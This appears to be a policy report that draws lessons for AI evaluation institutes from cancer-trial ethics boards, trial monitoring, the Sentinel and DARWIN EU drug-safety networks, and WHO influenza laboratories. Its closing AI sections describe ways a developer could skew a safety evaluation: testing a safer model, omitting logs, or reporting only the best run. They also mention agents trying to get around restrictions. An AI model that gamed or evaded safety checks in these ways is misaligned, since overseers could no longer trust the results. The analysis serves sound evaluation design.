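The National Cancer Institute set up a central ethics review board in 2001, which at first shared the reviewing with the hospitals' local boards. The central board reviewed the protocol in full, and the chair or a small subcommittee of the local board could then accept the result, with minor changes to the consent form. A local board that rejected the central review had to do a full review of its own.

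Wagner, Murray and colleagues (2010), in *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, surveyed hospitals that had joined the board and hospitals that had not. Approval came 33.9 days sooner on average at hospitals that had joined, and their research staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on each initial review. Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner (2009), in *Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)*, estimated the savings at $717 per review, $321 in research staff time and $396 in ethics staff time. Very long reviews were also rarer. Wagner thought a trial's sponsor might care more about avoiding long reviews than about saving money, because predictable reviews make it easier to plan how many hospitals a trial needs.

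The central board cost about $161,000 a month to run. Its member hospitals completed about 148 initial reviews a month and saved about $717 on each, or $106,000 in total, so the arrangement lost about $55,000 a month. It would have needed about 225 reviews a month to break even, roughly 50% more. This assumes the board's costs stay the same when more hospitals join, which is plausible for reading a protocol but less so for answering the hospitals' questions.

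The central board completed 12 initial reviews in 2008, or one a month. At that pace, it would need about 225 hospitals per protocol to break even, though this figure is rough because hospitals also open trials that the board approved in earlier years. If a hub served the International Network's ten members at the same monthly cost and did one job a month, it would have to save each member about $16,000 per job. A shared test harness might save that much in programming, but a shared review of a short document almost certainly wouldn't.

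The calculation leaves out any benefit from getting treatments to patients sooner, so it probably understates the board's value. The evidence for the calculation is only moderately good. Hospitals chose whether to join, and those that did may already have been better organised. Staff estimated their own hours, and only 60% of the research staff and 42% of the ethics boards replied. NCI paid for the study, and the head of its central board initiative was a co-author. Wagner and colleagues did not compare the quality of the reviews because review quality has no standard definition.

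The 34 days probably also exclude a delay at the central board. The survey measured time from when a hospital's staff began the paperwork, but the central board had to approve the protocol before a hospital could accept its review. In 2007 the median time for that approval was 157 days, and the slowest took 447. Until May 2009, NCI did not approve a trial until the central board had finished, so hospitals that had never joined also had to wait.

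NCI then ran the two reviews in parallel. It agreed deadlines with the board and the trial's organisers, and made the trial's lead investigator and statistician available during board meetings so that questions could be settled immediately. The median fell from 95.5 days in 2008 to 45 days for the first nine trials under the new process. NCI made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, but none of them moved any work between the centre and the hospitals.

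### Ending the second review

Some member hospitals were still repeating the central board's work. They spent time on amendments and periodic reviews of ongoing trials, which the central board was supposed to handle, and the survey found no significant saving on either. Jacquelyn Goldberg, who headed the central board initiative, told Relias Media that some places had been doing an unnecessary extra review for a couple of years. As with CGIAR's joint programs, the central board saved less than it could have because members kept doing the old work.

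By 2011, membership in NCI's central board had stalled at about 45% of sites. In 2013, NCI made the board solely responsible for reviewing its trials at member hospitals. Massett and Hampp (2017), in *Leading the way*, report that 81% of the 2,228 institutions in NCI's trial system had joined by 2017. More than half of the 413 that had not joined by the end of 2016 had recruited no patients since the 2013 change.

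The gain in speed was greatest when a trial changed partway through. In eight trials that had major amendments, hospitals still using local boards took between 18 and 73 days on average to reopen, while hospitals under the central board could make the change within 24 to 48 hours. This comparison overstates the central board's advantage if, as seems likely, its time was counted only from when it approved the amendment. Even so, a network with ten days of access to a model could not wait for each member's committee in turn to clear changes to an AI test.

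The central board still needed local knowledge, which it collected through worksheets. Institutions and lead investigators filled these in every year, and investigators completed another for each study. The worksheets covered state and local laws, standard consent wording and the patients the hospital served, including those who didn't speak English. They shifted some of the coordination work rather than removing it. The board's helpdesk received 6,819 queries in 2016, half of them about the local review process, and the average time to resolve a query rose from 2.2 days in 2013 to 5.8 days in 2016.

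Members were fairly satisfied. In one NCI network, 84% of respondents said the board met or exceeded their expectations. In another, which ran early-phase trials, 56% of lead investigators rated the board four or five out of five. Massett and Hampp worked for NCI, and respondents in the first survey were the network's own leaders and key staff.

Faster approval can still mean more work for the hospital. At the University of Michigan, studies reviewed by outside central boards spent 79 working days in start-up, compared with 114 for studies the university reviewed itself, according to figures published by AACI, an association of American cancer centres. But the outside reviews took more staff effort. A coordinator who knows one local board well has to learn the forms and habits of each new central one.

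Ending local review also removed a check on NCI, which sponsors the trials and runs the board that approves them. A member hospital can no longer use its own board to reject a protocol. When NIH decided that nearly all the multi-site research it funds must use a single board from January 2018, academic institutions objected that reviews would get worse and local influence would disappear. Accreditors renewed the central board's approval in 2015, and the FDA inspected it that year and found no problems. But following good procedures doesn't prove that the board spots ethical problems as well as the hospitals' own boards did.

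A smaller network can avoid much of the fixed cost of an ethics board by using an existing one. StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials, uses the board at the University of Cincinnati, which is also its coordinating centre. That board has approved 17 studies since 2014, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026). A separate board that cost as much as NCI's did in 2008 would have spent more than $1 million per approved study.

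### Two years to open a cancer trial

Ethics review was only one of the steps that delayed NCI's trials. The Cooperative Groups, the research networks that designed and ran NCI's large trials, involved more than 3,100 institutions, 14,000 investigators and 25,000 patients a year. Roehr (2010) reports in *Institute urges overhaul of US cancer trials network* that planning and opening a new trial took two years, and that about half were never completed.

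These figures accompanied *A National Cancer Clinical Trials System for the 21st Century* (2010), which NCI had requested from the Institute of Medicine, the national advisory body. The report lists the reviews a trial could go through. Local and central ethics boards could both examine the consent form. Two NCI branches and the Food and Drug Administration dealt with regulation, and three separate parties carried out start-up reviews. Each party had its own legal or scientific reason for its review, but many of them reviewed the same trial.

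The executive summary from the National Academies called for agencies to review trials at the same time or, preferably, jointly. Simultaneous reviews save time and let each agency keep its authority. Five 30-day reviews take 150 days in sequence and 30 days in parallel, as long as no reviewer demands a change that the others then have to review. A joint review also saves staff time, but the reviewers have to agree on one decision.

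The report also recommended that the groups integrate and that NCI spend less effort on oversight and more on helping trials proceed. NCI responded with a plan to merge the nine groups that ran adult trials into four, according to Fierce Biotech's *NCI announces plans to reinvigorate clinical trials*. NCI's James Doroshow says in The ASCO Post's *Implementing a National Cancer Clinical Trials System for the 21st Century* that the median time to open a phase III trial fell from 830 days in 2006–08 to 395. He credited new targets for the improvement, so it is weak evidence for merging the groups. A network of AI institutes could set deadlines for each step of a joint exercise without reorganising.

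### Local doctors and central committees

Trials that score outcomes centrally usually score them locally too. In a stroke trial, doctors at the hospital first judge whether a patient has had another stroke, or how disabled the patient is. They then send scans, videos or notes to a committee of experts who don't know which treatment the patient received. The committee's judgment usually replaces the local one in the analysis. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes this as a common practice without a strong evidence base.

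The case for a committee depends on what kind of mistakes the local doctors make. A scorer's sensitivity is the share of real events that the scorer counts, and specificity is the share of non-events that the scorer correctly leaves out. If p is the true rate of events, the scorer will record:

recorded rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 20% of untreated patients and 15% of treated patients really have a stroke. The table shows what four invented scorers would record.

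| Scorer | Untreated | Treated | Difference in points | Treated ÷ untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% in both groups | 22% | 17.75% | 4.25 | 0.81 |
| The same, but sensitivity 70% for treated patients | 22% | 14.75% | 7.25 | 0.67 |
| Strict committee: sensitivity 80%, specificity 100% | 16% | 12% | 4 | 0.75 |

The second scorer makes the same errors in both groups, which makes the treatment look somewhat weaker than it is. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) simulate this situation in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, assuming that scorers don't know who received which treatment. The third scorer knows who was treated and gives those patients the benefit of the doubt, which makes the treatment look better than it is. A committee that doesn't know who was treated can correct this, provided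 the hospital's notes aren't already slanted.

Cancer trials are a good place to look for such a bias because many are open-label, meaning that doctors and patients know which treatment is being given. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared local and central scoring in these trials. The estimated treatment effect on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, differed slightly but systematically between the two. There was no sign of a systematic difference for the share of patients whose tumours responded to treatment. Only about half of the reports that mentioned both kinds of scoring gave both results, so the true difference could be larger if researchers tended to leave out comparisons where the two disagreed more.

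In heart failure trials, the choice of scorer also made little difference to most results. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that local and central scoring gave closely matching treatment effects for death from heart disease, whether alone or combined with hospital stays for heart failure. The effects matched less closely for hospital stays alone. Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, but they have to use judgement to decide whether heart failure was the reason for a hospital stay.

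In the PARAGON-HF trial, the committee's verdicts gave a borderline result, while the local doctors' verdicts gave a positive one. When experts rescored the hospital stays by looser criteria, the result was also positive. The standard of proof seems to have mattered more than whether a local doctor or a central expert applied it.

Committees typically confirm events that hospitals report and reject those without enough documents, which removes false events but also some true ones. The strict committee in the table, for example, gets the correct ratio but counts only 80% of the events, so its estimate is less certain and a positive result could become borderline.

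This evidence covers many trials and thousands of separate judgements about patients, and it is fairly good evidence that central scoring seldom changes a trial's result. It is weaker evidence on whether the committee or the hospital scores more accurately. The committee's verdict is also an opinion, and it can repeat the hospital's mistakes because the committee works from documents the hospital chose to send.

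### Scoring a patient and scoring a model

As in a clinical trial, someone scoring a model's output applies written criteria to an ambiguous record, and a person close to the case may notice things that a distant expert misses, such as a misleading word in Malay. Scorers can also favour a model they know, much as a doctor can favour a new drug. An evaluator can hide the model's name, but an experienced scorer may still recognise its style.

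Central scoring is easier to do well in AI evaluation than in clinical trials, because a trial committee sees only some of what the doctor saw at the bedside, while an evaluator can send a complete transcript to as many scorers as needed. If a distant scorer lacks something, it is usually the language or the cultural background, which extra documents can't fully supply.

The other difference, which makes the medical results less reassuring, is that a trial compares two groups, while a safety evaluation often reports a single rate, such as how often a model helps with a harmful request. In a trial, errors that affect both groups equally partly cancel out, so a scorer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity barely changed the comparison in the stroke example. A single rate has no second group to cancel the errors. If a model helps with harmful requests 2% of the time, the same scorer would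 record 6.7% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05), more than three times the true rate.

Even comparisons between models or languages are safe only if the scoring errors are equal across them, and the automated judges in the joint testing exercises erred by different amounts in different languages. In this respect the judges are more like a doctor who knows which treatment each patient received than one who doesn't, because that knowledge can make scoring errors differ between treatment groups.

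### Visits to 99 HIV sites

*Monitoring substudy*, from the Danish research centre CHIP, describes three ways trial organisers can check a hospital's work. In central monitoring, staff at the centre look for problems in the data that hospitals submit. In local monitoring, the hospital's own staff check their medical and regulatory files. In on-site monitoring, outside inspectors visit the hospital. CHIP supplied inspectors for START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment.

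START's organisers used the trial to test whether the visits were worth making. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) describes how they randomly assigned 99 sites to annual visits and 97 to none, balancing the groups by country and expected size. All 196 sites had central monitoring and checked their own files twice a year. The experiment therefore measured what visits add to the other two methods, and did not test whether visits could replace them.

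The inspectors made 469 visits. The table shows how many participants had each kind of serious problem on record.

| | Annual visits | No annual visits |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 99 | 97 |
| Participants | 2,107 | 2,264 |
| Participants with any main problem | 134 (6.4%) | 85 (3.8%) |
| Sites with any main problem | 56 | 34 |
| Consent violations | 56 | 41 |
| Participants who should not have been eligible | 12 | 1 |
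| Main trial outcome reported over six months late | 23 | 16 |
| Fraud or altered data | 0 | 0 |

The odds of a recorded problem were 1.7 times as high at visited sites as at unvisited ones (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). Because the visited sites were chosen at random, the most likely explanation is that inspectors found problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Visited sites also had more late reports of other serious illnesses and unplanned hospital stays (34 participants, compared with 19 at unvisited sites).

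Most of the extra problems had minor effects. A 2021 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, examined the experiment closely, and lead author Klatte includes the review in a doctoral thesis. The most common consent violation was a missing signature page from the latest form, and follow-up found no participant without proper consent. Site staff, rather than inspectors, had first noticed 38% of the eligibility violations.

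The visits took 16,599 hours of work, which cost $1,244,925 at $75 an hour, and travel cost another $790,467. The total was $2,035,392, or about $4,300 a visit. If the visited sites had recorded problems at the same rate as the others, about 79 of their participants would have had a recorded problem instead of 134. Each of the 55 extra cases therefore cost about $37,000 to find. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits had limited value for START.

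Random assignment makes this the strongest single piece of evidence on any of the three tasks. However, the organisers had to redefine consent violations before they analysed the results, because sites had documented consent inconsistently, and nobody checked how many problems remained undiscovered in either group. The review rates the certainty of the main finding as moderate and the certainty of the cost finding as very low.

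The search found no fraud at 99 sites, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of sites (3 ÷ 99, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), even if inspectors never miss a case. Sites may also behave better because they know that someone might visit. Even in the group without annual visits, the organisers could visit any site that worried them, and they made six such visits.

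### Choosing which sites to visit

Organisers can also match the amount of inspection to the risk. Two large studies compared this approach with intensive visits by counting the serious problems that remained afterwards. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them, the German study ADAMON. Auditors found at least one serious uncorrected problem in the records of 59% of participants under risk-adapted monitoring and 64% under intensive monitoring, which took 2.7 times as much time on site.

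The other study, OPTIMON, found the opposite pattern, with problems in 40% of participants under the lighter scheme and 34% under the intensive one. It did not show that the lighter scheme was good enough by the study's own standard. Combining the two studies gives a risk ratio of 1.03, almost no difference, but the confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.33, so lighter inspection could plausibly leave anywhere from a fifth fewer to a third more participants with problems.

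Data held centrally can help inspectors decide which sites to visit. In one small study, statistical checks flagged 12 sites as suspicious, and inspectors found serious problems at 11 of them, compared with two of nine other sites. Warning signs were less useful in TEMPER, a larger British study, where inspectors found serious problems at 37 of 42 flagged sites but also at 34 of 42 matched, unflagged sites. When the researchers ignored failures to renew consent after small changes to a trial, the gap widened, with serious problems at 86% of flagged sites and 60% of unflagged ones.

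*Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) found that 36 of 37 British academic trial units used central monitoring to guide or supplement their site visits.

Cutting inspection can also shift work to other people. In a French study, inspectors checked only the most important data against patients' records, which reduced their time from 317 hours to 140. But the unchecked data then led to 587 more queries, which took 294 hours to answer. Inspection cost €5,841 less, but the extra work elsewhere cost €8,922, so the total cost rose by €3,081.

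An AI evaluation should be easier to check remotely than a clinical trial, because a test harness can record every prompt, tool call and answer, while a hospital's database holds only what someone typed into it. A hub could read a partner's logs remotely and find faulty tasks like those the institutes found in their cybersecurity tests. Logs are much less useful for checking who can enter the room where a partner keeps dangerous test questions, or whether the partner did practice runs that it never submitted. Site visits may be far more useful for checking these than they were in START.

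## Drug safety networks that send the question to the data

Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Regulators look for them in the records that insurers and hospitals keep, but no single organisation has enough records, and few want to hand over their patients' histories. Two regulators therefore leave the records where they are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up Sentinel after a 2007 law required it to monitor drugs using data on 100 million patients. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) set up DARWIN EU in 2022. In both networks, a hub writes one analysis, partners run it on their own records, and the hub combines the totals they send back.

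AI evaluators have a similar problem with test questions that are too dangerous to circulate and models that developers won't allow off their premises.

### One question about clozapine

Both agencies have recently used their networks to study clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment. Clozapine can cause agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so patients need regular blood tests. EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making* (2026) describes the European study and the steps involved in such studies.

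EMA's drug safety committee wanted to know how often, and especially when, agranulocytosis occurs in new users of clozapine. The committee decides at its plenary meetings which studies to start, and EMA checks whether its partners have suitable data. Nearly 80% of the topics EMA assessed in the year to February 2026 passed this check. For the clozapine study, EMA used five databases covering more than 40,000 patients.

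The study then needs a protocol that specifies who counts as a new user, what counts as a case and how long to follow each patient. The hub has to turn the protocol into code only once, because every partner has already converted its records to a common data model, a shared set of tables and codes. Suppose one hospital stores prescription dates in a column called "rx_date" and another in one called "Verordnung". After conversion, both are in the same column of the same table, so one line of code finds each patient's first clozapine prescription in either hospital. The main alternative, according to Filion (2025), is a common protocol. Partners then keep their own formats and each writes its own code.

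Before a DARWIN EU partner runs the code, its own review board usually has to approve the protocol. Approval takes between 14 and 78 days, with a median of 23. Eight partners have umbrella approvals, so they don't have to submit a full application for every study.

Sentinel sends its programs through PopMedNet, software that passes each request to the partners to review and answer (PopMedNet, 2021). The programs run unmodified at every site, according to slides from the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016). Partners return results to the hub, usually as summaries rather than patient records.

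Most quality checks happen before anyone asks a question. Each time a Sentinel partner refreshes its data, it runs a program from the hub that checks more than 900 parameters and lists errors for the partner to fix (Sentinel Operations Center, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)*, 2025). DARWIN EU checks each partner's data when the partner joins and at every update, about twice a year.

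Finally, the hub combines the results. If one partner reports 30 cases among 10,000 patients and another reports 10 among 20,000, the pooled rate is about 13 per 10,000. Publishing only that figure would hide a sixfold difference between the partners, whose own rates are 30 and 5 per 10,000. In the real clozapine study, agranulocytosis was very rare in all five databases and most cases came in the first two months, although the median time to a case varied by country. The committee considered these results alongside other evidence and recommended less frequent blood tests.

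The FDA used its own network, Sentinel, to study the same drug. It checked whether patients were getting the blood tests that a compulsory safety programme required, and reviewed the records of some who had developed low white-cell counts. It presented the results to its advisers in November 2024 and ended the programme in June 2025. The two regulators reached similar conclusions from separate data, but they studied different questions, so neither study repeated the other.

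### Who can refuse and who sees the results

Sentinel's partners control every use and transfer of their data, and a DARWIN EU partner's review board can reject a protocol. One refusal doesn't have to stop a study, because a typical DARWIN EU study uses six of the network's 40 partners and the hub can often ask another. But a partner that takes part has no say in the analysis, because it runs the hub's code as written.

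The company that makes the drug neither holds the records nor runs the code. EMA lets companies comment on some protocols, particularly for complex studies of their own products, and tells them the results. US law gives companies a smaller role. If the FDA can use Sentinel to answer a safety question that arises when it approves a drug, it must do that instead of ordering the company to do a study.

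The table compares the two networks. The American patient count includes some people twice, because anyone who changes insurer can get a new identifier.

| | Sentinel | DARWIN EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Insurance claims, some linked to medical records | Hospital and primary care records, registries |
| Patients | 371 million identifiers, 129 million people currently enrolled | Over 250 million in Europe, nearly 230 million in the US |
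| Common data model | Its own, which stays close to the original records | OMOP, which other research networks also use |
| Studies | 86 in 2022–24 | 41 completed and 32 under way in the year to February 2026 |
| What the hub publishes | All results, and the code for studies that compare treatments | Protocols and reports, with links to the code to follow |

Sentinel's data model keeps each partner's original codes where it can, because translating them loses detail. DARWIN EU's partners work in 18 European countries with different coding systems, so they have to translate more, despite the loss of detail, before one program can run everywhere.

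Sentinel is also moving away from leaving all the raw data with its partners. Insurance claims show that a patient had a blood test but often not the result, so Sentinel has added a collection of medical records linked to claims. It chose the suppliers partly for their ability to share raw data with its researchers. Sending out a standard program and getting back totals may not be enough when the hub needs to read doctors' notes.

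### Time, money and conversion work

The median DARWIN EU study takes 4.8 months from protocol approval to results. Simple studies take 4.6 months and complex ones 5.5, so the difficulty of the analysis explains little of the time. These figures exclude the months spent agreeing on the question and writing the protocol.

A hub can work much faster when it has the data itself. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) describes a tool that FDA staff use to design simple studies of drug use. The hub's staff then run these studies within a week on a commercial database, without sending anything to partners. The FDA uses the results to check sample sizes and coding practices before designing larger studies.

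EMA planned for DARWIN EU to complete about 100 studies a year from 2025 (EMA, 2025), but the network completed 41 in the year to February 2026. It has delivered about 110 since 2022, according to EMA's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)*. The network fell short partly because its studies have become harder. The number of complex studies rose from 18 to 35 in a year, and the median number of partners per study rose from three to six.

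In March 2026 the FDA awarded Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, whose research institute runs Sentinel's hub, $31.7 million to keep the system running, according to FDA's *Contract for Sentinel System Bridge Contract of Services*. If that pays for one year and the FDA runs studies at its 2022–24 rate of about 29 a year, the average cost is about $1.1 million per study. An extra study would probably cost far less, since most of the money presumably maintains shared data and software. EMA's annual report gives no cost for DARWIN EU.

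It is unclear how many hours the partners spend converting their records, but the work is ongoing. Sentinel's partners refresh their data every three to 12 months and have to deal with any errors the checks find. New subjects also require more conversion. DARWIN EU's two most complex studies are largely preparation for later ones. One determines how to record pregnancies and link mothers to their children in 17 data sources from 12 countries, and the other improves the cancer data from 17 sources in 14 countries. CGIAR asks its centres to standardise only a few core variables, which takes much less work but would not let a hub run one program everywhere.

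### Different answers from identical code

Common code removes one source of disagreement, but the databases still differ in whom they cover and how doctors or insurers record an illness. *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* reviews studies that counted illnesses in the general population, so that regulators could tell whether those illnesses became more common after COVID-19 vaccination. It describes a project that used a common protocol and data model to count cases of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, in eight European databases. The highest rate for 2019 was six times the lowest. *Characterizing the incidence of adverse events of special interest for COVID-19 vaccines*, which used the same analysis and definitions across eight countries, also found large differences between medical records and insurance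 claims.

Comparisons between treatments tend to vary less than simple rates because, as in clinical trials, errors that affect both groups equally partly cancel out.

*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* tested identical comparisons in four databases. It measured disagreement with a statistic called I²:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if the result is negative

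Here k is the number of databases. To get Q, researchers take the difference between each database's estimate and the pooled estimate, divide it by that database's standard error, square the result and add up the squares. An I² of zero means the estimates differ no more than expected by chance. With four databases, an I² below 0.25 means a Q below 4.

Of 2,570 comparisons with enough data in all four databases, 58% had an I² below 0.25. If the databases had differed only by chance, about 74% would have been below that threshold (the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is below 4). So there was some real disagreement between the databases even with identical code, but they agreed fairly well on more than half of the comparisons.

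The researchers then calibrated the estimates by running the same analysis on pairs of drugs and illnesses that they believed were unrelated. They treated any effect they found there as an error, and used the size of these errors to correct the other estimates and widen their margins of uncertainty. Calibration raised the share of comparisons with low disagreement to 83%. That is higher than it would be if the estimates differed only by chance, so part of the improvement probably came from wider margins rather than closer estimates.

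Some differences between databases are real. ADHD drugs, for example, are used more in Scandinavia than in Spain or Germany, and a hub that adjusted its data until the countries matched would remove that finding.

### The analyst's choices

When every partner runs one team's code, a second team has to study the same question to show how much the results depended on the first team's choices. The review of background rates describes two American projects that used similar insurance data and similar definitions of transverse myelitis. Both found the highest rates among people aged 55–64, but the rates differed by a factor of four to six. The data were not identical, so the analysts' choices may not explain the whole gap.

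*Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease* reports a repeat of a published study of diabetes drugs and lung disease. The new team counted fewer first hospital admissions than the original team and found a higher rate of flare-ups, but its estimates of the drugs' effects were consistent with the original. When the team extended the work to other databases, one showed no effect for the drug class as a whole, perhaps partly because its data began only after 2015.

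These few cases are not a systematic test, but they suggest that analysts' choices can change a rate a great deal and a comparison much less. A network that relies on one hub's code should therefore sometimes pay another team to answer the question from scratch. Sentinel makes this easier by publishing its code, so outsiders can see exactly which choices they might make differently.

### Complaints and replies

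EMA surveyed the people who had requested DARWIN EU studies, and 27 of 40 replied. About 30% of respondents had used the results in a formal regulatory decision. Another 44% said the study had improved their clinical or methodological knowledge, and 15% had used it to prepare for shortages or emergencies. These answers are self-reported, and people who found a study useless may have been less likely to reply.

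Requesters' most persistent complaint was that results varied too much between countries to compare or interpret. EMA is responding by converting more of the data, aligning definitions and explaining its choice of databases in every report. It accepts that some of the variation reflects real differences between patients and health systems. Requesters also wanted clearer reports, and EMA has introduced new templates.

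Regulators often need an answer within weeks, which EMA says is impossible while local boards have to approve each protocol. Umbrella approvals help, but EMA expects little further gain in speed and now puts quality first. This seems fair, although local review takes only 23 days of the 4.8 months, so the boards can't be the only cause of delay.

Sentinel's main weakness is that the FDA cannot use it to assess many safety concerns. Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA considered using it for 330 concerns and found it inadequate for 197, or 60%. In 2022–24 the FDA found it inadequate for another 134. Leaving aside some concerns about pregnancy, the most common reason was a lack of clinical detail such as laboratory results (60 concerns).

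The FDA has responded by adding the linked medical records, which cover more than 25 million people. These are more detailed than the claims data but cover far fewer patients, possibly too few to study rare side effects or new drugs. Sentinel's hub wrote both assessments of Sentinel, the later one with the FDA, which funds it. The count of failures is probably reliable, since neither the hub nor the FDA has a reason to exaggerate it, but outsiders might judge the successes more harshly.

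### Partners with secret tasks

In an AI version of these networks, secret test questions could take the place of patient records. Suppose three institutes each have 50 questions about making pathogens and none may share them. A hub could write the test harness and the scoring program. Each institute would put its questions into an agreed format, use the hub's software to test the same model, and return the number of dangerous answers, so the hub would get the totals without seeing any of the questions.

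The hub could send quality checks along with the code, as Sentinel does. A simple program can confirm that every file a task mentions exists, which would have caught the misnamed "encrypt.txt" in the institutes' joint cybersecurity tests.

However, this method protects test questions less well than patient records, because a record can stay in the hospital throughout a study but a question has to reach the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the institute hides its questions from the hub but still sends them to the developer being tested. The questions stay fully secret only if the institute can run the model on its own computers or the developer cannot read what passes through its servers.

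The totals are also harder to combine because one institute's questions may be much more difficult than another's, whereas clozapine is the same drug in every country. If a model gives dangerous answers to 40 of 50 questions at one institute and 10 of 50 at another, the hub can't inspect the questions to find out why.

An institute would need local approval before the model arrives. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while a typical DARWIN EU board takes 23 days to approve a protocol. The institute would therefore need a single approval covering a class of tests, and would need to have converted its questions in advance.

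### Code that runs inside a developer

A hub could also send its code to the developer. This would suit material that a company is unlikely to release, such as logs of how its staff use an unfinished model. The hub might write a program that counts how often an AI agent tried to get around a restriction, and the developer would run it on millions of logs and return the totals. METR already relies on figures that Anthropic supplies, and shared code would at least make every developer count the same way.

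But a developer, unlike a hospital, has a stake in the answer. It may lose sales or have to delay a release if its model looks dangerous, whereas a hospital gains little if clozapine looks safe. In the drug networks, the drug's maker has the most at stake, and neither regulator lets it run the analysis. An AI hub that sent its code to a developer would be letting the company it was testing run the analysis.

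The developer could influence the result without changing the code. It could test a safer version of the model, leave out some of the logs, or run the test several times and report only the best result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts and each run has 100 independent attempts. The standard error of each run's result is three percentage points, so a developer that reported only the lowest of five results would report about 6.5% on average.

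Sentinel's 900 checks would not prevent this, because they are meant to find mistakes by partners that want the data to be right. An AI hub would need its own staff, or an independent evaluator, to start each run and keep the full log. It could also repeat some tests on the public version after release, although different results might come from added safeguards rather than dishonesty.

A developer's refusal would also do more damage than a hospital's refusal in a drug network. If one hospital declines to study clozapine, other hospitals have patients who take it, but only the developer has its unreleased model. The hub could at least publish a list of the questions each developer declined to run.

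## The World Health Organization's influenza laboratories

The drug safety networks leave patient records where they are, but influenza researchers have to move virus samples because few countries have the laboratories to study a virus in full. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, in which many national laboratories collect viruses and a few specialised ones analyse them. For almost 20 years, its organisers have checked members' accuracy by having them test identical samples. The network has continued despite one country's refusal to share viruses and the departure of WHO's biggest funder.

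### From a swab to a vaccine

National influenza centres do the first stage of the work. A country's health ministry designates a centre and WHO then recognises it, according to WHO's *National influenza centres*. The laboratory must be able to monitor circulating influenza and isolate viruses, among other things, according to *Improved Global Capacity for Influenza Surveillance*.

The centres test samples from patients with flu-like illness or severe respiratory infections. They try to isolate any influenza virus they find, then send a representative selection to a collaborating centre, as WHO's *Operational Guidance on Sharing Seasonal Influenza viruses* (2017) describes. Because this selection determines what the specialists see, the guidance limits how it is chosen. In the Americas, according to PAHO's *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating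 Centres*, centres should send samples from the past four to eight weeks and give priority to viruses whose subtype they can't determine and to samples from clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks.

The collaborating centres study a virus's genes and how antibodies react to it, which helps show whether the existing vaccine would still work. The Melbourne centre alone received 12,180 positive samples in 2024, according to *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (2026). The work requires expensive laboratories, high-level biosafety facilities and the ability to do animal studies, as WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) explains.

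WHO lists seven of these centres: two in the United States and one each in Australia, China, Japan, Russia and the UK. The table also includes two smaller groups of specialised laboratories. The count of H5 laboratories comes from an older WHO fact sheet and may be out of date.

| Tier | Number | Main requirement | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National influenza centres | Over 130 countries send samples | Ability to monitor influenza and isolate viruses | Screen samples and forward a selection |
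| Collaborating centres | 7 | Advanced laboratories, high biosafety, animal studies | Analyse viruses, prepare candidate vaccine viruses, advise on strains |
| Essential regulatory laboratories | 4 | Designation by WHO | Link surveillance to vaccine development |
| H5 reference laboratories | 13 | Designation by WHO | Confirm new viruses that may pass from animals to people |

Every February and September, WHO brings experts together to recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain. About 50 scientists spent a week on this in Istanbul in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). In 2019, only eight of the world's 17 influenza transmission zones sent enough samples before the vaccine meeting for the centres to identify new variants reliably.

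The tiered system lets most countries take part in surveillance without paying for a high-security laboratory. AI institutes could divide their work similarly. Every partner could run ordinary tests and forward the transcripts that fit no known category, but only partners with secure facilities would test for the most dangerous abilities. With published criteria, a partner such as Kenya, which wrote tasks for Singapore to run, would also know what it needs before it can run them itself.

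WHO is adding to the top tier. It has designated, or will soon designate, further collaborating centres in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong. It expects them to help build capacity, particularly in poorer countries.

### Ten coded samples

In a proficiency test, every laboratory analyses the same sample and its answer is compared with a reference value. WHO began one for influenza in 2007, after several outbreaks of human infection with H5N1, a bird influenza. It tests how well laboratories use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to detect.

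WHO (2011) describes the two rounds held in 2010. A public health laboratory in Hong Kong sent each participant ten coded samples. Nine contained influenza viruses of various types and strengths, and one contained no virus. Some samples were pairs with similar contents, so the organisers could see whether a laboratory gave the same answer twice. Participants used their own methods and had a month to reply. They received the correct answers soon after the deadline and a summary of everyone's methods later.

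The table shows how participation and accuracy changed. The 2012 figures come from WHO's *Detection of influenza virus subtype A by polymerase chain reaction* (2013).

| Panel | Laboratories reporting | All scored samples correct | All scored H5 samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, 2007 | 64 | 67% | 77% |
| Early 2010 | 139 | 85% | 90% |
| Mid-2010 | 158 | 86% | 91% |
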